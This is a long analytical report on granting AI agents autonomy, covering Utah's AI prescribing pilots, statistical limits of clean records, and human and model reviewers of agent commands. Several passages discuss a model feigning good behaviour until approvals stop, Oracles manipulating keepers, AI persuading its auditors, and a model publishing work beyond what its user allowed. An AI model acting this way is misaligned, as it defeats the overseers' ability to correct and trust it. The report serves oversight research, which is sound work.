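The state's own account differs in its details. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must independently approve every prescription at first. The company can apply for lighter review only once physicians agree with at least 95 per cent of the system's decisions and the system has missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a fixed rule that makes the system block a case or pass it to a person, for example when the patient is pregnant or under 18. Reviews then become weekly, and are later replaced by a monthly audit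 of at least 10 per cent of cases. The office describes two pilots at once, which may explain some of the differences.

In both accounts, moving to a new stage changes when a physician reviews prescriptions but doesn't add treatments to the list. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. Each one is backed by a human physician's licence throughout, so a good record reduces supervision of the system without making it responsible for anything.

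The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, takes the comparison with staff further by suggesting a "digital residency" as one possible way to license AI. The state would monitor the system during the residency.

Some doctors and campaigners object. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that it requires detailed monthly reports and can change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic misses its safety benchmarks. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, complained that in such pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". It does, but staged autonomy is meant to reduce review in this way, so the complaint is persuasive only if the record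 is too limited to justify the change.

A legal objection is harder to answer with a good track record, however long. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether an AI tool can legally prescribe at all.

### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 0.05 and solve for p:

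(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the agent would have had less than a one in twenty chance of such a clean record.

| Cases in a row without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

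When the risk is moderate, a feasible number of clean runs can support wider permission. The clean-up script was worth running on the live database if its chance of being bad was below 0.0099, and about 300 clean runs would support a figure that low. Three would be enough on the disposable copy. But an organisation that can accept only one failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean cases, and a physician who spends two minutes reviewing each one would need 1,000 hours.

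A clean record also doesn't separate good agents from slightly worse ones very well. An agent that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 61 per cent chance of getting through 500 without a failure.

Real pilot programmes don't require perfect records. Legion Health, which uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah, must reach more than 98 per cent agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. It could meet the first requirement with four disagreements, for which a similar calculation gives an upper bound of about 3.6 per cent on the disagreement rate. It could meet the second with nine, for which the upper bound is about 1.6 per cent.

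A disagreement is not necessarily a failure. The State of Utah reports that in Doctronic's early data, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and most disagreements carried only mild risk. Reviewers can also miss failures, since a physician who sees the AI's suggestion first may accept a bad one. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, 500 cases with no failures found support an upper bound of 1.2 per cent on the failure rate, rather than 0.6.

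Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, a reviewer would disagree with up to 20 of the 500 prescriptions that the system issues by itself, and would see them only after the patients had received them. This seems tolerable for acne cream, but would be much less so for a drug with a narrow safe dose.

### Verification levels for an agent's skills

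In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) proposes attaching permission to an agent's skills rather than to the whole agent. A skill is a package of instructions, scripts and reference material that an agent loads for one kind of job, such as filing expenses. Metere, whose company makes software for running agents, argues that if the harness asks a person about every irreversible action, busy people will approve everything. Under his proposal, the operator would verify each skill before the session begins, and the harness would use the result to determine when to stop asking.

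| Level | Evidence | When the harness asks a person |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Before every irreversible action |
| Declared | A trusted person has examined the skill and vouches that it keeps to a list of actions | Before irreversible actions outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test involving destructive agents | As for "declared", but the harness ends the session if its log doesn't match what changed |
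| Formal | A computer-checked proof that the skill keeps to the list | As for "tested" |

Metere calls the formal level aspirational. Reversible actions run without a prompt at every level, because the harness can undo them.

In the test, several agents take turns on a set of sample files, under instructions that push them to delete and alter things. The operator then compares the files with the harness's log. Every change must match an approved action, and every action in the log must match a change. Metere planted faults in 21,600 simulated runs, and the comparison caught all of them. It raised no false alarms in 5,400 clean runs. The planted faults were of the four kinds that the comparison catches by design, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the software does what Metere built it to do. It is weaker evidence of a very low error rate than the rule of three would suggest for 5,400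 clean results.

A skill can pass this test without doing good work. Metere acknowledges that the comparison covers which action the agent took on which file, but not what it wrote there. If a person approves adding one line to a file and the agent adds a different line, the skill still passes. A skill that counts the northern region twice could therefore reach the "tested" level and save its wrong total without asking anybody. The proposal rewards evidence that a skill stays within its limits, so anyone who wants correct work to earn permission would have to add an output check.

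### What experienced users do

Many users already loosen their oversight without a formal scheme. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other agents that run on Anthropic's models. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

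Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, but as they gain experience they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

This supports staged autonomy, though not very strongly. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may just have been changing a setting they disliked. The most common reason for interrupting (32 per cent) was to supply technical context or a correction, which suggests that users were often steering the work rather than preventing harm. An interruption can also come too late to prevent harm.

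There is also some reason to doubt that users base an agent's autonomy closely on its record. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that the autonomy they gave their agents varied more between developers than between kinds of work. If the record were decisive, one might expect large differences between kinds of work, because agents are better at some than at others. Perhaps a developer's temperament matters more. When developers were asked what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible, not just reliable.

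### Rare cases, new models and unfamiliar tasks

The rule of three puts an upper limit on the average failure rate, but not on the rate for any particular kind of case. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a condition that makes a treatment dangerous, and the system always misses it. A sample of 500 patients would probably include nobody with that condition, so the system would pass.

Utah has faced a version of this problem with Doctronic's pilot, which covers 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Originally, the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions, or little more than one per drug on average. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed the rule so that each group of medications needs 250 of its own. This is a clear improvement, although a group could still reach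 250 with very few prescriptions for its rarely used drugs.

Supporters can also reply that fixed limits should handle the known rare cases, as Nolla's hard stops do, and that testers can create such cases instead of waiting for them. For cases nobody has foreseen, supporters have to hope the agent asks for help, as a sensible new employee would. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

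New model versions are a more awkward problem, because the comparison with an employee no longer holds. A buyer with a good record remains the same person from week to week, but a company can replace an agent's model over a weekend. An agent that handles 100 cases a day needs 300 days to accumulate 30,000 cases, and developers may well release a new model before then.

Under Metere's scheme, any edit to a skill cancels its verification, and the new version must be tested again before the next session. But he designed the scheme to work with any model, and none of the five required fields in a skill's record identifies the model that will use it. After a model update, the same instructions could produce different behaviour while the skill kept its level. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) has a slower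 safeguard, requiring all parties to sign any change to Nolla's proposal, which includes its safety protocol.

A company can save time by running the new model on stored cases and comparing its answers with the old verdicts. This works well for prescriptions or sales totals, where the answer is all that matters. It works less well for an agent that acts over many steps, because the stored case contains what happened in response to the old model's actions.

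Utah mostly refuses to extend trust earned on familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones. Each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, and the state demands more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. A business with a general-purpose agent can't easily be so strict, since the agent may do something new every day.

An agent could have an excellent record overall but almost no record with irreversible actions, where permission matters most. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions in its sample of agents' tool use were irreversible. A record of 500 actions with that mix would include about four of them.

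Supporters reasonably reply that an agent can build up a record before it has any permission to act, by proposing actions for people to approve, as Nolla's system does with its first 100 patients. A company could count only the irreversible proposals and wait until there were enough. But the agent makes these proposals while it still needs approval. A model that was hiding its intentions would have a strong reason to propose good actions until the approvals stopped, and more good proposals made under the same conditions would not reveal this.

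## The view that the two questions cannot be kept apart

Permission and correctness may not be separate questions. This claim goes further than saying that one is evidence about the other, as a manager assumes when giving an agent more freedom because its past work was good. If an answer changes what its reader does, giving the answer is already an action. If the evidence a result needs depends on what people will do with it, nobody can judge the result without considering those actions. Deciding whether to permit an action may also require understanding the work, and checking the work may require running it.

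### Answers that act on their readers

The sales manager's agent had no permission to buy anything, but she relied on its wrong total when she placed the order herself, and the order filled her warehouse. Researchers concerned about much more capable systems have studied this problem in an AI that can only answer questions, which they call an Oracle. In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed how such a system might still gain power over its keepers, for example by feigning goodwill or by giving answers with hidden side effects. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even perfect confinement would leave this problem, since the answers affect the world. Zhu and Cai also treat the difference between advising and acting as one of degree, with a scale of delegated authority that starts with recommendations and rises through reversible actions under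 approval to direct changes.

The usual reply is that a deletion takes effect whatever anyone thinks of it, while a wrong total does nothing until somebody believes it. The rule for when an action is worth the risk shows how much this matters. Suppose the manager acts on a right output with probability g and on a wrong one with probability f. Showing her the output then has an expected gain of

(1 − q)gB − qfL.

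Suppose again that q = 0.05, B = 10 and L = 1,000. If she follows every recommendation, g and f are both 1 and the gain is −40.5, the same as if the agent placed the orders itself. If she follows every right recommendation but only one in ten wrong ones, the gain is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. Outputs are therefore safer than actions only if the reader can reject bad outputs.

Armstrong and O'Rourke try to protect readers in another way, by removing the system's reason to manipulate them. Their counterfactual Oracle works as follows.

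1. Someone asks a question that later events will settle, such as what a company will earn next quarter.
2. The Oracle writes an answer. Usually it then shuts down without any reward, and only afterwards do people read the answer.
3. Occasionally, at random, the software hides the answer from everyone, waits for the real figure and rewards the Oracle for accuracy.

The Oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. But it therefore predicts what would happen if nobody read the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small model to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies whose investors reacted to published forecasts. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The model's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody saw, but not for published ones. So an answer can be free of manipulation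 and still be wrong, which suggests that the two questions remain separate even for a system that only answers questions.

Their second design limits the Oracle to a short list of safe answers, such as "yes" and "no". This protection can fail when people combine answers. Even if every five-bit message is safe, two together have 1,024 possible combinations, some of which may be dangerous. Both designs also assume that the system optimizes only its reward for the current question, which may not be true of a modern language model.

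### Permitted channels that carry too much

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a related problem with ordinary programs. A customer runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program doesn't leak any of the data to its owner. The operating system can stop the program from writing to the owner's files or sending messages. But the owner must receive a copy of the bill, and the amount charged could encode information about the data.

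Lampson's remedy, which he called masking, lets the customer determine what goes into such a channel. The customer works out the bill in advance from published rates, and the owner can refuse the job. If full protection is too burdensome, the customer can instead limit how much information might escape. A standard bill format, for instance, could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

Masking is much less useful for an agent's main output. A company that uses an agent to write a client report can't specify the text in advance, because then it wouldn't need the agent. The report could be accurate and still include a salary that the client should not see. So a gate may need to inspect finished work even when it is correct.

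Lampson nevertheless treated leaks and bad work as separate problems. He hoped for technical safeguards against leaks, but saw no general protection against a program that does its job badly, other than certifying the program. He also noted that bad work leaves the customer with incorrect outputs as evidence for a claim, while a leak usually leaves no sign. This is a good reason to put more effort into preventing leaks beforehand. But incorrect outputs can also go unnoticed, as the sales manager's total did until the stock failed to sell.

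### How much evidence is enough

A checker has to know something about how work will be used to judge whether it is good enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this is true of science in general. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists who accept or reject one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. People need much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

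If Rudner is right, judging whether work is acceptable includes judging harm, which is also assessed at a gate. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do.

In Jeffrey's example, a test on a sample makes it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. Suppose the batch has a 0.001 chance of containing active virus. A good dose has a value of 10 for either patient, while a bad dose has a value of -1,000 for the monkey and -100,000 for the child. The vet should go ahead if the chance of a bad batch is below about 0.0099, but the doctor should do so only if it is below about 0.0001, so here the vet should go ahead and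 the doctor should wait. A scientist who accepts the batch as safe would mislead the doctor, and one who rejects it would mislead the vet. Always using the strictest standard would give the wrong answer for every less risky use. If the scientist reports the probability of 0.001 instead, both can decide correctly.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of 0.001 has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.001. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that physics books state Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving a probability.

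The dispute continues. Hatchwell writes in *Individual values and inductive risk* that arguments like Rudner's have become widely accepted, but defends Jeffrey's reply. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but argues that his conclusion still holds for scientists who advise governments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a machine similar to Jeffrey's scientist, a "Scientist AI" that would have no lasting goals and would only compute probabilities for answers to questions. The paper also considers how such a system might become an agent despite its design.

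Jeffrey's division works better when an agent hands over its work than while the agent is doing it. To reach a sales total, the agent may have to decide 300 times whether two similar rows record the same order. It can't usefully give the manager 300 probabilities, so it decides each time how certain it must be to merge the rows, and thereby accepts risks that she never considered. She can reduce this problem by telling the agent what the total is for and asking for a list of doubtful cases.

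Permission also affects how much evidence an output needs. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) argues that an algorithm that makes life-or-death treatment decisions by itself should meet much stricter standards of evidence than one that helps medical staff decide. The same applies if the manager lets her agent place orders without her. Her permission doesn't change how likely the total is to be right, but it removes a chance to catch an error, so she should demand a more reliable total first.

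### What a gate has to know about the work

Uploading code to a team's private project is routine, but uploading it to a public website with much the same command may expose the company's secrets. Anthropic has therefore given Claude Code's classifier a way to check, before an upload, whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The classifier also has rules about which kinds of confidential information may go where.

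A gate like this has to check something about the content, which the simplest permission systems don't do. But it doesn't have to check whether the code works, because a bug doesn't make confidential code any less confidential.

A gate sometimes has to check whether an agent's output is correct. Suppose a company authorises its agent to delete the records of customers who have bought nothing for seven years, but the agent writes a script that mistakenly tests for seven months. Running the script would exceed the agent's authority because the script is wrong, and a gate can discover this only by checking the code or its effects. Even a correct script would be unauthorised if the company had suspended all deletions during an audit. The company can also avoid relying entirely on the gate's reading of the code by making the gate refuse any script that would delete more than 1 per cent of the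 records.

### Where a trajectory leads

Some violations appear only over several steps, as in the example of the manager's shared project folder. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls a violation local if the proposed action alone reveals it, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, and cumulative if an overseer can recognise it only by connecting the action to earlier events or to the origin of the data. For instance, an email to a supplier looks ordinary unless the overseer knows that the agent built the attached spreadsheet from invoice rows the supplier must not see. The paper's monitor keeps a trusted record of each step, including its effects and where its data came from, and uses this record to predict the next action's effects.

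OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after using an internal model built to work alone for long periods. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model took unwanted actions that the company's earlier tests had not captured. In one case, the model published good work somewhere its user had not allowed. OpenAI paused access to the model and concluded that overseers must check what outcome the steps are working towards, as well as whether each step is allowed.

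OpenAI then added a monitor that follows the agent's whole trajectory as it develops. If the agent seems to be getting around a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, because its models had tended to lose them. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle unfamiliar kinds of failure, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like the ones it replayed.

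Judging where a trajectory leads requires some understanding of what the agent is making, so deciding permission this way is closer to checking the output. A monitor that understands the sales agent's steps might notice that the northern region appears twice. But its task is to judge whether the agent's actions should be allowed. With the shared project folder, it would need to notice that an outside designer could now see everybody's pay, whether or not the budget added up.

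Even a complete record of a run can leave open whether the agent's actions were permitted. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) formally proves that gates that check one action at a time cannot reliably enforce rules about the purpose for which an agent uses information. Suppose an assistant may read Emily's medical file to book a doctor's appointment but may not use it when arranging meetings. It writes to a client that Tuesday would suit her best. The message is fine if the assistant chose Tuesday because of her calendar, but it breaks the rule if the choice was based on her treatment. Because the wording is the same in both cases, a gate that checks only the message must either block a permitted message or let a forbidden one through. A monitor of the whole run may have the same problem because, as with secrecy, a single run can't show whether the file affected the choice. An overseer could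 test this by repeating the task with a changed file, which is closer to running an experiment than to approving an action.

### Work that must run before anyone can check it

People often can't tell whether a program works until they run it, so if they refuse to run programs they don't yet trust, they can never start. Proofs written in Lean pose the same problem. They look like documents, but *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, warns that code in the file can perform arbitrary actions when a computer builds it. A malicious file could compromise the machine, and no check run there afterward could be trusted. For this purpose, the manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs like malicious ones.

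For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called comparator, which separates running from judging.

1. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment.
2. The tool builds the agent's proof inside a sandbox and exports it in a fixed format.
3. Outside the sandbox, the tool checks the format, runs the proof through Lean's kernel and confirms that it proves the statement the person wrote.

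According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a successful run also guarantees that the proof uses no axioms beyond a permitted list. These guarantees depend on the sandbox, because if the agent's code could escape and change the checker, a pass would no longer be evidence of a correct proof. The check on the output therefore relies on a limit to what the agent's code can do.

This dependence is real but not circular. Permission to run something in a sandbox requires little trust, because the possible loss is small. For the clean-up script on a disposable copy, the threshold was about 0.67, so a team could reasonably run a script that was more likely than not to be bad. It could then use the results to decide whether to run the script on the live database.

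The order is harder to maintain when the only possible test is in the real world. Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that their Oracle can give a useful answer about whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tries the treatment in the cases where nobody reads the answer. A shop that wants to know whether an agent's new prices will raise sales must eventually charge those prices, though it can start with 1 per cent of its customers. If a full launch of bad prices would cost 1,000, this trial might cost 10, and if what the shop learns is worth 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. The shop still needs some confidence in the prices before testing them, but much less than for a full launch.

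### One record, two answers

An overseer could learn from a single log of Emily's inbox task both that the list was right and that the deletions were unauthorised. The same evidence can help answer the questions of permission and correctness even when their answers differ, and none of the arguments for merging the two questions refutes this. Investigating both together can save time, as long as the overseer doesn't treat a good answer to one as an answer to the other.

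A step that gives people more reason to trust an agent's output can also exceed the agent's permission. Suppose an agent tests a billing program on real customer accounts without asking. Real accounts provide better evidence that the program works than invented ones would, but the agent may have overstepped by reading them. A reviewer who gave the run a single score might let the stronger evidence make up for the missing permission.

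### Systems more persuasive than their readers

Separating the two questions is of little practical use if a reader believes whatever the system writes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far of how close AI systems are to being that persuasive. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems or human persuaders tried to change people's minds in text conversations. The human persuaders included tournament winners, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. On British policy questions, the debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did.

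A shift of about 13 points is far from complete control. The shift was also in political opinions, which people can't check the way they can check a row in a spreadsheet. More worrying, people could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

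In the formula for showing the manager an output, this means that f equals g. If she acts on half of all recommendations, right or wrong, the expected gain is half of −40.5, or −20.25. She would lose less if she were harder to persuade, but she could expect a gain only if she could tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The reply that readers stand between an answer and its effects therefore fails if a system is as convincing when it is wrong as when it is right, even if it doesn't always persuade them.

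Limits on the output can help a little. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while specially coached debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its advantage over the debaters disappeared. But those debaters still moved opinions by 9.7 points, so such limits reduce persuasion without removing it. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again, mostly about ten months later, but a manager who has to order stock this week can't wait that long.

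A better protection is to judge the work by a method that the system's arguments can't influence. The manager could have software recompute the total before she reads the agent's explanation, just as Lean's kernel checks a proof regardless of how convincing it sounds. Showing her the explanation would then be an action with its own permission check, and she would decide later whether to rely on the total. Where no such method exists, a person has to judge both the work and the agent's requests for permission, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI with bad objectives could use persuasion on its auditors. Permission and correctness would still be different facts, but an overseer who had come to trust the system could misjudge both.

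## Do reviewers stop dangerous actions?

Approving actions one at a time prevents harm only if the reviewer refuses the harmful ones. The clean-up script example assumed a user who always answers correctly, but most people would probably make mistakes after dozens of requests in an afternoon. In 2026 Anthropic measured how often people and its own model catch dangerous requests.

### Anthropic's trial

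Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

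The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews Claude Code's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the second model's block rate stayed level.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

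| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

At the testers' level of attention, having people check what auto mode lets through adds almost nothing. If the testers had reviewed all of it, they would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

These catch rates can be used in the clean-up script example in place of the perfect user. In that example, a good script was worth 10, a bad one was worth −1,000, and the chance of a bad one was 0.05. If a reviewer catches 13.6 per cent of bad scripts, and we subtract 1 for their attention, the expected gain is 9.5 − 43.2 − 1 = −34.7. This is slightly better than running the script with no review (−40.5) but much worse than not running it. If a model catches 89 per cent, and we subtract 0.01 for its review, the expected gain is about 4.

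The gap between people and the model is far too large to be chance, but it may be smaller in ordinary work. The testers' own code was not at risk, and a programmer responsible for a customer database might read more carefully. The commands were also plainly dangerous, so neither the people nor the model had to work out what a user had authorised. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent may partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since those who clicked through quickly would have seen more. Anthropic was testing its own product, though the announcement gives enough detail for others to repeat the trial.

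A reviewer could also score 100 per cent by refusing everything, and Anthropic gives no figure for harmless commands refused in the trial. In its earlier tests, though, the first version of auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff.

### People who are looking for danger

People catch far more threats when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 plays, the average player caught about two thirds of the threats, roughly five times the testers' rate.

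About 34 per cent of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew they were supposed to find them. A tester in Anthropic's trial saw one dangerous command in a session of ordinary ones. The game is therefore a poor guide to how many threats people catch at work, as Wauters acknowledges, but it suggests that most people can recognise a dangerous command if they are looking for one.

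The players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands. About 35 per cent of players caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45 per cent of the time. At work, a reviewer this suspicious would keep stopping the agent unnecessarily, and the programmer would soon look for a way to turn the reviews off.

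### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of requests, up from 93 per cent in Anthropic's report of March 2026. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. Its trial supports that conclusion, but the approval rate alone does not, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

OpenAI's model reviewer, Auto-review, approves an even larger share of requests than Claude Code's users do. Trębacz and colleagues report that it approved 99.1 per cent of requests to go beyond the sandbox in OpenAI's internal use, and they present this as evidence that it rarely gets in the way. They measured safety separately, on synthetic cases of an overeager agent sending data where it shouldn't, weakening security or doing something irreversible. Auto-review denied 90.3 per cent of those, close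 to auto mode's 89 per cent, but the two companies used different cases, so the figures can't be used to rank the products.

Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of permission prompts and 39 per cent of plans. This difference may not mean that they catch more dangerous actions when they review plans, since a user may reject a safe plan because she wants a different design. Nobody hid dangerous steps in the plans to test whether users would find them, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often users catch such steps.

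To measure how many attacks a reviewer stops, a test must also run the agent without the reviewer. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to run such a test with planted instructions. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded when those models ran without a reviewer, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. Against an OpenAI model in Codex, 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded without review and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70 per cent. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, responded to the announcement in August 2026 by saying that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but that he wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about attacks.

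### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from having to approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Users of Claude Code and Codex avoid these requests in much the same ways. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval.

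*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information, for instance by showing a short command that ran a longer script. A few cases involved both problems. These reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because users who had no trouble don't file them.

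In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers with careful code review habits were no less likely to do this, so someone who reads every line an agent writes may still approve the commands it asks to run without checking them closely. Agents' explanations don't necessarily help, since they give reviewers more to read. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1 per cent of the software practitioners surveyed said they sometimes cut short or skipped an agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

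If attention runs out, sending more requests to a person can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 agent actions and a reviewer whose reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, catches 60 per cent of dangerous actions after 45 and 20 per cent after 65. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest-looking 64 per cent, 42 per cent got through.

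Turan says that this result follows from the assumed curve and that a study of real reviewers is still missing. Anthropic's trial provides part of one, and its testers did worse than the simulated reviewers. Even early on, they caught only about one dangerous command in six, so a shorter queue alone would not have made them reliable. But nobody in the trial had a very short queue, such as the three requests out of 10,000 actions that reached users in OpenAI's snapshot.

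### Flagged sessions in real use

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

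This comparison is useful because it concerns real work, but nobody assigned users to a mode at random. People who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If one session in 1,000 contained serious harm in both modes, but the safety systems flagged 16 manual sessions and 42 auto sessions in every 1,000, the shares would be 1 in 16 and 1 in 42, or about 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though both modes were equally safe. The true flagging rates may be very different, but without them the comparison gives the trial only modest support.

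### Danger that depends on what the user meant

The model reviewers do much worse when a command is harmful only because the user didn't authorise it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the first version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to cancel jobs or clean up old files. The user's aim was clear, but the request didn't specify exactly which jobs or files it covered. The tests produced 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81 per cent of the ones that went beyond what the user had authorised (95 per cent interval 73.8 to 87.4).

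Part of the problem was that the reviewer never saw 36.8 per cent of the actions, which were edits to files in the project folder. Among the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70.3 per cent of the bad ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the good ones. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the overall miss rate was highest, at 94.4 per cent, for actions on a single object and fell to 77.6 per cent for the broadest ones. The reviewer apparently detected an action's large scale more easily than its wrong target.

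Ji and colleagues say that this doesn't contradict the 17 per cent miss rate that Anthropic reported for the same version, because the workloads were so different. Anthropic's figure is also imprecise. It comes from 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

Newer reviewers had the same difficulty in November. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests through three products, including Alibaba's Qwen Code.

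| Product | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

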